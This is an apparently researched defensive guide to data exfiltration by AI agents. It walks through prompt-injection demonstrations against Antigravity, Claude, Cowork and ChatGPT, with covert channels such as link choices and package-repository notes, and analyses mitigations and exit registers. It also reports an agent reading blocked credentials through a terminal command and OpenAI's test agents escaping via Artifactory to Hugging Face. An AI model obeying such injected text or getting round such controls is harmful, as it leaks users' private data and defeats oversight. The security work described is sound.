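PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published in November 2025, describes a demonstration of data theft through a webhook. A user gave the agent in Google's Antigravity editor an online guide to connecting a program to Oracle's business software. The agent followed instructions hidden in the guide in one-point type. It collected code and Amazon cloud credentials, encoded them into a `webhook.site` address, and told a second agent to open that address in the browser. The credentials then appeared in the researchers' request log.

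Antigravity was supposed to keep the agent from reading the credentials because the project's `.gitignore` excluded the file that held them. The editor's file-reading tool blocked access to the file, but the agent displayed its contents with a terminal command. The researchers had accepted the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for a person's approval. The attack required the browser tools to be on, but PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out without them.

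PromptArmor published without first reporting the flaw to Google because Google already warned users about data theft. In a March 2026 update, an unofficial guide by Agentpedia said `webhook.site` was still on the default list. That is weak evidence for the current version, but users can check the list in Antigravity's settings. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the harm if a key leaks by any route.

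### Uploading to Anthropic under someone else's key

Anthropic's default list for Claude's code-running environment looked much safer because it was short and consisted mostly of sites for downloading software packages. But its first entry was `api.anthropic.com`, Anthropic's API, and in October 2025 Johann Rehberger began to wonder what an attacker could do with it.

Rehberger found that the interface accepts file uploads of up to 30 MB and stores each file in the account whose key accompanies the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes a document whose hidden instructions included his own key. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Claude had refused many earlier versions, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. It was more likely to comply after he surrounded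 the upload with harmless code.

Rehberger reported this on 25 October, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. Five days later the company told him that such flaws are in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report. The path was still open in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork.

Two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in tests that the same upload worked there. The user connected a folder of property documents and added a Word file disguised as a skill, with instructions hidden in tiny white text. Cowork then uploaded the largest file it could find, a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers, to the researchers' account without asking for approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records the same way.

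Anthropic has since changed the design. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own, and InfoQ (2026) reports that a proxy inside that machine now accepts only the session token issued to it. A request with an attacker's key therefore fails even though the domain is still on the list. The proxy also blocks headers used for server-side fetching, which could otherwise make Anthropic's server relay data as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Rehberger had suggested much the same fix in October, with the environment allowed to communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

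Customers can also restrict which accounts can be used from their own network. According to the security company Pluto Security, a business on Claude's Enterprise plan can have its proxy add a header containing its organisation ID to every request to Anthropic, which then rejects accounts from other organisations. The feature is meant to stop employees from switching to personal accounts, but it also covers the API, so it should reject an attacker's API key too. This works only if the agent's traffic passes through a company proxy that can decrypt it and Anthropic checks the header. Many services offer no equivalent.

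Account checks also cover only the traffic that reaches them. Pluto Security warns that Cowork's web search bypasses the product's network restrictions, so an administrator who relies on those restrictions needs to switch web search off separately. Anthropic's engineers have put most of their effort into limiting what an agent can reach, and Anthropic acknowledges that "many of the most surprising security failures" have happened in that area.

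### Notes in a shared package repository

OpenAI applied a stricter rule to the containers (isolated environments) in which ChatGPT runs code, giving them no direct access to the internet. In September 2026, Check Point Research disclosed that one ChatGPT account could still receive another account's email through these containers.

The containers still needed to install software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that OpenAI supplied the packages through an internal installation of Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes them. Containers from different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they could all contact Artifactory.

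Artifactory also lets programs attach name-value properties to a stored item. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials inside each container gave write access as well as read access to some of these properties. Check Point's researchers wrote a property from one account and read it from another. They split data that was too long for one property across several.

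An attack using these notes worked as follows:

1. The attacker used their own ChatGPT account to write a command into a property.
2. The victim opened a shared conversation with a hidden instruction to check that property.
3. The victim sent an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also read the attacker's command.
4. ChatGPT retrieved messages from the victim's connected Gmail account and wrote them into another property.
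5. The attacker's session read the messages from there.

The instruction could also arrive in a prompt that the victim pasted or in a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another user had configured. The victim had to encounter the instruction, so an attacker couldn't pick any account and read its mail. What ChatGPT could take depended on which apps the victim had connected.

Blocking internet access kept containers from reaching outside servers, but it didn't stop this attack because the attacker was another ChatGPT customer, with a container behind the same block. The emails stayed within OpenAI's systems until they appeared in the attacker's own chat, so a search for unfamiliar destinations would have found none.

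OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the Artifactory installation, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026). The published accounts describe a demonstration and don't mention any theft.

Another service in the same position could have the same flaw. Giving containers read-only credentials would stop them from writing notes, but a download counter that every customer can see would still let one container signal to another, as Meged showed with Hugging Face. Giving each account its own repository would remove the shared record, but many packages would have to be stored or downloaded repeatedly.

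A package repository that can reach the internet can also act as a relay. IlSoftware.it compares Check Point's finding with an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026. During internal security tests, OpenAI's experimental agents wrote files into Artifactory to exchange messages, then found ways to make it send internet requests for them. They eventually reached Hugging Face's systems. This was a real intrusion, but it involved different vulnerabilities from the ones Check Point found, and the agents worked out the methods without instructions from an outsider.

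### What Codex's internet settings leave open

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can run tasks in the cloud, where internet access is off by default while the agent works. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users can turn it on for each environment and limit it by domain and HTTP method. They can start from an empty list of allowed domains, use a preset list called "Common dependencies", or allow every domain. Willison called this approach sensible in June 2025. The Chinese edition of the page, *智能体互联网访问*, gave the same choices in September 2026.

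The one exception to this default is for setup scripts, which run before the agent starts and have full internet access so they can install packages. A malicious package that runs during setup could therefore send out whatever it can read, regardless of which domains the user has allowed for the agent.

The method restriction permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. HEAD requests a page's headers without its contents, and OPTIONS requests a list of the methods the server accepts. In the documentation's example of what this can prevent, a GitHub issue contains instructions for Codex to run a script that sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server in a POST request. The restriction would block that request. But a script that put the same message in a URL and requested it by GET would succeed if the user had allowed the server's domain.

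| What the agent attempts on a permitted domain | With only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
|---|---|
| Upload a file to a stranger's account, as in Cowork | Blocked |
| Add a comment through GitHub's programming interface | Blocked |
| Open a `webhook.site` address containing a password | Allowed |
| Submit a Google Form through a prefilled link | Allowed |
| Raise a public download counter | Allowed |

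The restriction does slow down the theft of large files. Base64 turns a 30 MB file into about 40 MB of text, and sending that would take at least 5,000 URLs of 8,000 bytes each instead of a single upload. Someone might notice 5,000 requests, but an attacker needs only one request to steal a password or an access token.

The choice of domains therefore matters even when the agent can only read. The "Common dependencies" list has about 70 entries, including `google.com`, `azure.com` and `github.com`. OpenAI's page doesn't explain whether an entry also covers subdomains, and the list contains evidence for both readings. It includes `launchpad.net` and `ppa.launchpad.net`, and the second would be redundant if entries covered subdomains, but it also includes `githubusercontent.com`, which is of little use without its subdomains.

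Whether allowing a domain also allows its subdomains greatly affects who can read a request. Microsoft lets customers give their rented machines names ending in `cloudapp.azure.com`. If `azure.com` covers subdomains, an attacker could rent such a machine and read the agent's requests in its log. A GET request would be enough to carry the data out. If `google.com` covers subdomains, the agent could also reach Google Forms. A user can test this by allowing only the parent domain and having Codex request a harmless page on a subdomain.

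Codex also runs on a user's own computer, where commands have no network access by default either. OpenAI offers a proxy that applies domain rules to these commands and any programs they start. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), an unofficial guide, describes a "limited" mode with the same three methods. That mode also disables SOCKS5, a general way of relaying connections, because the proxy can't check whether an encrypted connection relayed this way is only used to read data.

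If a project downloads packages from one registry, starting with the empty list and adding that registry is safer than using the preset. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. The user can learn from each failed download which domain the project needs, but an unnecessary entry on the preset list causes no error and may stay unnoticed.

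## Can an agent that may open only known links still leak?

Codex's settings restrict which domains an agent may contact, but the model can still write any address on a permitted domain. ShadowLeak depended on that ability, because the model had to put the stolen data in a new address. OpenAI and Anthropic have each introduced a rule under which ordinary software checks the whole address before the agent opens it and blocks any address the model might have made up.

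### OpenAI's index of public addresses

According to OpenAI, its crawler, a program that finds public web pages as a search engine does, has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the page opens. Otherwise, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning that includes the address.

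The crawler can't have learned Zoë Hart's order number from a conversation with the shop's agent, so an address in the index is unlikely to contain it. Under this rule, the agent could open the courier's page of delivery times without asking anyone. It would have to ask before opening the tracking page for order #48213, because the crawler has presumably never seen that address. The rule stops legitimate lookups as well as data theft, and a person has to tell them apart.

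OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first domain can miss where a request ends up. A strict list also causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them. An indexed address can still redirect to an attacker's server, but the model has added no data to the address that the redirect could pass on.

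OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url. It covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself. A page in the index may still contain hostile instructions, and an agent that follows them could put the data in an email or a ticket instead.

### Anthropic's list of permitted sources

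Anthropic's web fetch tool, which lets Claude read web pages, checks where in the conversation an address came from. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for developers, lists three permitted sources:

- messages from the user
- results from client-side tools, which the developer's own software runs
- results from earlier web searches and fetches

Claude can't fetch an address that appears only in its own output. The documentation still warns of "residual risk" and advises developers who worry about leaks to switch the tool off, limit the number of fetches or restrict the domains.

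"Messages from the user" can include a stranger's text. As Willison (2026) pointed out in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* when the tool first appeared, developers often paste outside material into the part of the input labeled as the user's. If the shop's developer pastes each ticket there, every link in a hostile ticket counts as coming from the user. Fetching the ticket through a client-side tool doesn't help, because links in that tool's results count too.

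A client-side tool can also let the agent open an address it composed itself, which the rule otherwise prevents. The newer Chinese edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, explains that links in a tool's results count as known by default, even when the results repeat text that Claude wrote. A hostile ticket could therefore lead Claude to compose an address containing an order number, run a command that prints it, and then open it.

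Developers can close this gap with a setting called `url_sources`:

```json
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": {"type": "none"},
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{"type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search"}]
  }
}
```

With these values, Claude can open addresses from the user's messages and web searches, but not from client-side tools or pages it has already fetched.

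The tool also refuses an address that seems to contain a credential, such as a password, unless the developer's instructions or the user's message supplied that credential. This would stop some credential theft, but not an address containing a customer's name.

| | OpenAI's index | Anthropic's web fetch tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | Whether a crawler has recorded the exact address | Whether the address appeared in a permitted source |
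| How an attacker can get a link accepted | Publish the page and wait for the crawler | Put the link in text that counts as a permitted source |
| How a composed address might still get through | The user approves it after a warning | A client-side tool repeats it |

### Sending a message by choosing links

Suppose a customer submits a hostile ticket with two ordinary links to their own website, instructing the agent to open the first if the shop has flagged them for fraud and the second if it hasn't. Neither address contains private data, and both existed before the agent read the ticket. The customer still learns the answer by checking which page the agent requested.

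An attacker can receive whole words by supplying one link for every letter and digit. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researcher Zvika Babo did this to ChatGPT after OpenAI had repaired ShadowLeak. The repair made ChatGPT open links exactly as it found them, so Babo's hostile email supplied a complete link for each character, plus one for a space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail, it read the email, found the private information and opened the links that spelled it out. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, as in ShadowLeak.

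Babo also made a version that numbered the links by position, with one link for "a" in the first place, another for "a" in the second, and so on. The attacker could then put the characters in order even if the requests arrived out of sequence.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware presented the details in January 2026 as a demonstration, not a known theft. It claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but doesn't give the number of trials. After the fix, ChatGPT could open only certain links from an email. One way a link can qualify is by appearing in a well-known public index, according to the press report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

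Six months later, *The Memory Heist* (Ayush Paul, 2026) described a similar attack on Claude's everyday chat app. Claude keeps a summary of a user's recent conversations and can search the older ones. Paul wanted an attack that needed no unusual settings, code execution or added tools, so he used only Claude's memory and its ability to read web pages.

Claude could open links it found in pages it had already fetched. On his site, Paul claimed that an AI assistant had to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time. Each page linked to more pages, and the sequence Claude opened spelled out the answer. Paul's server logged his name, employer and hometown, and nothing in the conversation alerted him. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would not have seen them.

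Willison reports that Anthropic paid no bounty and said it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic has since stopped the chat app's fetch tool from following links inside fetched pages. As a result, Claude can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless a search finds the chapter or the user supplies its address.

The developer documentation still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source by default, so the repair may not cover a company that builds its own agent on Claude. The `url_sources` values above remove that source. Search results are still permitted, and an attacker whose pages rank well for an unusual phrase could in principle supply a few links through them.

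### How much each choice can carry

Like a choice among the values of a ticket field, a choice among *N* links can carry up to log₂ *N* bits. A secret of *s* bits therefore needs at least

r = ⌈s / log₂ N⌉

requests, where the brackets mean rounding up. This assumes that the model may open a link more than once and that the attacker knows the order of the requests. A random six-digit login code contains 19.9 bits, and many access keys contain 128.

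| Links available | Bits per request | Requests for a login code | Requests for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 128 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 4 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 13 |

These numbers are minimums, and an actual attack may need more requests. Programs often write a 128-bit key as 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A model that spells out the key in this form makes 32 requests. To make only 25, it would have to convert the key to a notation that uses all 36 letters and digits, and a mistake in the conversion would make the key useless. Errors in a name matter less because a reader can usually guess a missing letter.

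An attacker can get 36 links into OpenAI's index without much trouble. Johann Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably has that many indexed pages already. An attacker could also use thousands of links and explain in the injected text what each one means. Rehberger described the idea in 2023 and says OpenAI's paper on its index acknowledges it.

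Limiting the number of requests protects long secrets better than short ones. Anthropic's tool has a `max_uses` setting for this but no default limit. If a developer sets it to five, an attacker with 36 links can't get a 128-bit key in one turn of the conversation but can still get a login code.

Even so, the rules greatly reduce how much an attacker can take. An address of 8,000 characters, filled with Base64, could carry about 48,000 bits in one request. Sending the same amount by choosing among 36 links would take more than 9,000 requests, so stealing an email archive or a customer list this way is impractical.

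### Caching and refusing repeat visits

Rehberger also suggests that the agent's software could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a second visit in that time doesn't reach the attacker's server. It could also refuse to open the same full address twice in one session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either of these. Anthropic's tool caches pages, mainly for speed, and developers can turn caching off in newer versions.

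Both measures prevent an attacker from using the same link twice in a message. Their effect on ten requests, with 36 links available, depends heavily on whether the attacker knows the order:

| Condition | Calculation | Most that ten requests can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats allowed, order known | 10 × log₂ 36 | 51.7 bits |
| No repeats, order known | log₂ (36 × 35 × … × 27) | 49.7 bits |
| No repeats, order lost | 49.7 − log₂ (10 × 9 × … × 1) | 27.9 bits |

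If the agent can't open the same link twice, an attacker needs 30 requests instead of 25 to leak a 128-bit key, provided the order of the requests survives. If the order is lost, the attacker can tell from the log only which of the 36 links the agent opened, which gives at most 36 bits. An agent preserves the order if it waits for each page before requesting the next, but may scramble it by requesting several at once.

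The simplest letter-by-letter attack would work less well than the table suggests, because it couldn't spell a name with a repeated letter. Babo's numbered links already avoid this problem. The links for "a" in the first and second places have different addresses, so the agent never opens the same link twice, and the numbers give the order of the letters. Ten requests can again carry 51.7 bits, but the attacker now needs 360 links.

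Paul's site gets around a ban on repeats in another way. Each page leads to new links, so the agent always has a fresh address to open, and the path records the order. OpenAI's index would make this design much harder to use, because the crawler would need to have recorded a page for every possible beginning of the message. For four characters, that comes to about 1.7 million pages, compared with 144 for numbered links.

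Caching and refusing repeats therefore seem worthwhile, since they inconvenience users little, but they stop only the simpler versions. Limiting how many pages the agent may open from an unfamiliar site would also restrict the other two designs, unless the attacker spread the links over several sites.

Any per-session limit also resets when a new session starts. In another of Babo's demonstrations, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory. ChatGPT then read the attacker's email and followed the instructions in it each time the user sent a message, even in a new chat. At 27.9 bits per session, an agent could leak a 128-bit key in five sessions if it sent a different part each time.

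### Does every product apply the rule?

Rehberger calls OpenAI's index a "significant improvement" but not a complete solution. He also doubts that every OpenAI developer will know about the check and use it.

OpenAI's earlier record gives some support to that doubt. Rehberger reported the leak through images in early 2023. That December, ChatGPT's web interface began checking with an OpenAI server whether an image was safe before displaying it (Willison, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). OpenAI didn't explain how the server identified safe images, and its Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check. Rehberger later demonstrated an attack that bypassed the check and sent personal information to an outside server (Embrace The Red, *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*). OpenAI stopped that attack by strengthening the check around August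 2025.

PromptArmor found a similar gap in OpenAI's log viewer, the web page where developers read the logs of their own applications. The viewer displayed Markdown images insecurely, so an image that an application had blocked could still send out data when a developer opened the log.

PromptArmor's demonstration against Codex is stronger evidence because it came in April 2026, three months after OpenAI described the index. No crawler could have recorded the Google Forms link that Codex filled with email text, so Safe Url evidently didn't cover that route at the time. A company that uses several products from one vendor therefore has to check each of them.

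### The value of one bit

The number of bits leaked is a poor measure of the harm. Suppose an agent has access to a company's board papers, and an outsider's email tells it to open one of two links depending on whether the board has approved a sale. A single request reveals the answer, which could be worth a lot of money to someone who trades the company's shares. Neither caching nor a ban on repeats would prevent this leak.

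The attacker could also use a single link and treat the absence of a request as a "no". But a missing request might instead mean that the model ignored the instructions. Using a separate link for each answer removes that ambiguity, though both methods carry at most one bit.

Single bits also add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one customer account from a million, if each answer halves the accounts that remain. The shop can't easily prevent a customer from asking twenty questions, because its support agent has to read every ticket. But the shop can stop the agent from opening links in tickets once the agent has looked up private records. If the agent opens those links before the lookup, its choice of which ones to open can't depend on the records.

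## How do you list every exit an agent has?

The shop can make its agent open a ticket's links before it looks up private records, but that rule covers only page requests. The same agent also writes replies, emails and notes, and other systems act on what it writes. The shop's staff can look for all of these exits in seven steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, every screen that shows its output and every log that stores it.
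2. For each one, list the fields the model controls.
3. Name who chooses the destination.
4. Name who can read the result now, and who might be able to read it later.
5. Follow the side effects, which are actions that other systems take because of the agent's output, until nothing new appears.
6. Record how much data each exit can carry, whether staff can undo a leak and whether a person approves the action.
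7. Repeat the steps when a tool, a permission or an integration changes.

The staff then have an exit register, a table with one row for each exit.

Attackers make a similar list. They may find out which tools an agent has to locate exits such as the ability to send email, according to *Tool Definitions*, an entry in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the American research organisation MITRE. The Radware researchers behind ShadowLeak did this by questioning ChatGPT's agent about its tools.

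### Tools, screens and logs

Suppose the shop's agent has seven tools:

| Tool | Fields the model fills in | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Ticket number | Returns the ticket's text and history |
| `search_orders` | Search terms | Returns matching orders from the shop's database |
| `reply_to_ticket` | Ticket number, text | Publishes a reply to the customer |
| `add_internal_note` | Ticket number, text | Saves a comment for staff |
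| `send_email` | Recipient, subject, body | Sends a plain-text message |
| `fetch_page` | URL | Requests a web page and returns its text |
| `post_to_staff_chat` | Text | Posts a message in one fixed staff channel |

If the tools come from MCP servers, the developer can request a list of each server's tools, with their names, descriptions and parameters. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, has an `inspect` command that prints these lists for the agents on a computer. To get them, the scanner may have to start a server by running the commands in its configuration file, so Snyk recommends running the scanner in an isolated environment if the configuration comes from someone else.

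Reading the list doesn't take long. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025), reviewers checked a language model's summaries of MCP tools. They spent about ten seconds on a simple tool and up to a minute on one that searched several sources.

However, a tool's name and description can be misleading. Notion's search tool also opened URLs, and `postmark-mcp` added a recipient that wasn't in the model's tool call. The developer should check what each parameter accepts and, where possible, read the code that uses it.

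Screens and logs belong on the list because displaying text can cause a web request. In this example, employees read the agent's summaries and logs in a program that shows only plain text, so neither is an exit. A program that displayed images would need its own row in the register. In information-flow control, software labels data and checks the labels before an agent acts. Microsoft similarly suggests that this software treat a displayed link to a host that isn't on an allowlist as a public channel.

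The two read-only tools, `read_ticket` and `search_orders`, aren't exits here either. The shop runs its own order database, and its help desk doesn't notify customers when someone opens their ticket. An outside company running the order search would see the search terms, and if the help desk sent read receipts, a customer could learn something from their timing.

### Following the data to its readers

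A drawing called a directed graph helps with steps 3 to 5. The staff write down each place the data could reach, including people. They draw an arrow from one place to another if something at the first can change what the second receives, when a message arrives, or whether it arrives at all.

An outsider can learn something private through the agent only if a path of arrows leads from the private records to that outsider. To find everyone the data can reach, the staff start with a set R₀ that contains only the private records. In each round, they add every place that is one arrow away from the set:

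Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : an arrow leads from some u in Rₖ to v}

Here ∪ means "together with". The staff stop when a round adds nothing new, which must eventually happen because the drawing has a finite number of places.

The shop's drawing contains these paths:

```
private records → agent
agent → ticket reply → customer
agent → email → recipient
agent → page request → site operator
agent → internal note → webhook → courier → tracking page → customer
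agent → staff chat → link preview → linked site's operator
```

The last two depend on settings outside the agent. The help desk's automation rule for tickets tagged "damaged" sends the courier every new comment, including internal notes, and the courier shows the comment on the parcel's tracking page. A customer can add that tag by choosing "damaged parcel" on the contact form. The staff chat app also has link previews turned on.

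| Round | Places added to the set |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent |
| 2 | Ticket reply, email, page request, internal note, staff chat |
| 3 | Customer, email recipient, site operator, webhook, link preview |
| 4 | Courier, linked site's operator |
| 5 | The courier's tracking page |
| 6 | Nothing new |

Someone who looked only at the tools would probably count the reply, the email and the page request as exits but miss the internal note and the chat message, which look safe because only staff are supposed to read them.

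Round 6 adds nothing to the set because the tracking page leads to the customer, who was already in it. But the page is a second way for data to reach the customer, and it would stay open even if the shop started checking every public reply. So the staff need to record every path, even when it leads to someone they have already found.

Zoë Hart may see her own order, so a reply that contains it isn't a leak. It helps to trace a record that none of these readers should receive, such as another customer's home address.

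The same drawing shows how many arrows the shop would have to block. Matsuoka uses the term "cut set" for a group of controls that together block every path of an attack. The shop could block every path by removing the agent's access to private records. If the agent keeps that access, the shop has to block at least five arrows, because five paths lead from the agent to outsiders and no two share an arrow.

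The drawing can only show the arrows that the staff know about, and the agent's developer may not know about most of them. The help desk's administrator can list its automation rules and webhooks. Another employee may manage mail forwarding, and someone else may know whether outside contractors can join the staff channel. The shop may have to ask the courier what it does with the comments it receives.

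An exit register should keep a suspected arrow until someone has shown that it doesn't exist, because a missing arrow can hide a leak, while an unnecessary one adds some checking. Matsuoka uses the opposite default for attack graphs and records a link only if a source directly documents it, which prevents a paper from overstating the evidence.

### The completed register

The shop's register has five rows, one for each path from the agent:

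| Exit | Trigger | Fields the model controls | Who chooses the destination | Who can read it now | Who might read it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reply | The agent posts a public reply | Ticket number, text | The model, through the ticket number | The customer and anyone copied on the ticket | Readers of a help article based on the ticket |
| Email | The agent sends a message | Recipient, subject, body | The model | The recipient | Anyone to whom the recipient forwards it |
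| Page request | The agent opens a page | URL | The model | The site's operator | Anyone with access to the site's logs |
| Webhook | The agent adds a note to a "damaged" ticket | The note's text | The administrator who wrote the rule | The courier, and the customer through the tracking page | Anyone with access to the courier's claim records |
| Link preview | The agent posts a link in the staff chat | URL | The model | The linked site's operator | Anyone with access to that site's logs |

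The destination column shows why the register needs a row for each exit rather than each tool. The developer fixed the channel for `post_to_staff_chat`, so an attacker can't send the message elsewhere. But the model writes the link, which determines which server receives the preview request. With the webhook, an attacker can't change the address but can add the tag that makes the help desk send the request.

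Step 6 adds three more columns, which are easier to read in a separate table:

| Exit | How much it can carry | Can staff undo a leak? | Does a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reply | A long text | Partly: they can hide the reply but can't recall its notification email | No |
| Email | A long text | No | Yes, an employee approves each message |
| Page request | One URL per request | No | No |
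| Webhook | A whole note | Only if the courier deletes it and nobody has read it | No |
| Link preview | One URL per link | No | No |

These entries help the shop decide which exits to deal with first. The webhook stands out because it can carry a whole note to a customer without anyone's approval. Exits with low capacity still belong on the list, since one URL can hold a password and even a choice between two links can reveal a secret.

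The approval column should also record what the approver sees. An employee asked to approve an internal note would see its text but not the courier's address, so they would have little reason to refuse.

People also approve things they should refuse. Willison quotes a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in August 2026. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic used the result to promote its automatic approval mode, which by Anthropic's count would have blocked 89% of these actions. Paid testers may also take less care than employees protecting their own company's data. Even so, the shop shouldn't assume that an approval step will stop most leaks.

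### Keeping the register up to date

Suppose the shop gives its agent an eighth tool, which adds tags to tickets. The tool sends nothing outside, but the agent can now tag any ticket as "damaged", which triggers the webhook. Previously, only tickets that already had that tag could leak through the courier. The staff therefore have to trace all the paths again, even if the new tool doesn't seem to be an exit.

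MCP makes some changes to a server's tools easy to detect. Under the version described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a program can subscribe to a notice that a server's list of tools has changed. Servers should also return their tools in a consistent order, which is meant to help software reuse stored lists but also makes it easier to compare today's list with last month's. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists W003, a warning the company's scanner gives when a tool's description has changed.

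These checks won't detect a change to a tool's code that leaves its description the same, or a change in another system, such as a new automation rule or a contractor joining the staff channel. The shop could require anyone who makes such a change to tell the person who maintains the register. It also needs to review the register on a fixed date, because some changes happen without anyone at the shop deciding anything. For example, Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw became possible when a permitted domain's registration lapsed.

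A company has even less control over servers that others run. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and concluded that operators treat them as short-lived services and don't consistently check their security before deployment. A tool on such a server may change or disappear without notice.

### Toxic flow analysis

Software can do part of this tracing. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, which looks for tools that seem harmless separately but that an attacker could combine to do harm. Snyk includes the method in its scanner.

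The scanner looks for possible data leaks by identifying tools that match the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Invariant Labs calls them untrusted content tools, private data tools and public sink tools. A public sink tool can send information to the attacker or make it public, for example by writing to a public code repository.

A single tool can belong to all three groups. The analysis builds a graph of the orders in which the agent might use its tools, then scores the sequences that could lead to a leak. Invariant Labs ran its own analyser on GitHub's MCP server and found the flaw in which an agent put private information in a public pull request.

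Invariant Labs argues that a defender has to consider every possible combination of tools. Seven tools have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, including the empty one, and 50 tools have more than a quadrillion. But a defender can find the exits by tracing the arrows once with all seven tools, because any path that exists with some of the tools also exists with all of them.

The scanner should find a toxic flow in the shop's agent because `read_ticket` returns text from strangers, `search_orders` returns private data, and `send_email` can send that data to anyone. The scanner should also treat `fetch_page` as a public sink. Snyk classified the agent's ability to make web requests that way in its analysis of the attack on Cursor through a Jira ticket.

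But the scanner probably wouldn't identify the internal note or the staff chat as exits. According to Snyk, it gets its information about MCP tools from the servers' descriptions, but the shop's automation rule is in the help desk's settings and the preview setting is in the chat app. A developer might restrict replies, emails and page requests after the scanner's warning and wrongly assume the agent had no exits left.

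Toxic flow analysis can also use data collected while agents run. That data would show the agent saving a note, but not the webhook request, which the help desk sends. An analysis would need the help desk's records to connect the two.

The scanner also shares tool names and descriptions with Snyk, though it doesn't store the contents of tool calls. The shop should check that its descriptions contain nothing confidential before running a scan.

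### Labels from a tool's maker

An MCP server can attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. Two seem useful for finding exits. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that doesn't change anything, and `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with external entities. According to Model Context Protocol, if a server leaves them out, programs should assume that the tool can make changes and reach the outside world. Many servers leave them out, and programs differ in how strictly they follow these cautious defaults.

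"External" can also mean either outside a company's network or outside the user's own computer. *Tool Annotations*, from the sales software company Outreach, takes a broad view and marks all of Outreach's MCP tools as open because they contact Outreach's servers. If the shop followed this practice, most or all of its tools would have the same label, so the label wouldn't help identify the exits.

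Nuxt, a framework for building websites, gives developers sample labels that mark tools as closed if they create, update or delete records. Those labels may be correct for a server whose records stay private, but a help desk developer who copied them would also mark `reply_to_ticket` and `add_internal_note` as closed, because both create records. Data can reach outsiders through either tool.

`readOnlyHint` has the same weakness as Notion's advice on approvals. Outreach's guide describes read-only tools as safe to approve automatically, and a tool's maker could accurately label `fetch_page` as read-only.

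The protocol's developers are discussing better annotations. A group discussing the subject says six proposals would change them. One, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, concerns trust and sensitivity. The list of key changes in the protocol's July 2026 version includes none of the six.

More precise labels would help with the exits that a tool's maker knows about. A help desk vendor could state that customers can read public replies. But a label written for all the vendor's clients can't include the shop's own automation rules. The group is also considering labels on the results that tools return. These could in principle show that a note had triggered a webhook, but only after the data had left.

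### Catalogues of attacks

A catalogue can help staff find exits they might overlook. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, another entry in ATLAS, describes how attackers can get an agent to put sensitive information into a tool's parameters. The tool then sends it somewhere the attacker controls, such as an inbox, document or server. The examples include editing documents and updating customer records as well as sending email, so someone who had thought only about messages might add the ticket tools to the list.

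The entry's wording also has gaps. It refers to tools that can perform "write operations", so a reader using it as a checklist might skip `fetch_page`. An attacker also doesn't have to control the place where the data goes, since the customer can read the reply in a help desk that the shop controls.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, has one for agentic applications. The shop can use it, like ATLAS, for ideas about what to look for, but neither shows which automation rules its help desk runs.

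### How many MCP tools can send data out?

A public survey may already have classified a company's tools. Zhao and colleagues attempted such a survey in 2025, covering 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They took the servers from two hosting sites and an open-source list, and included only servers packaged for direct installation.

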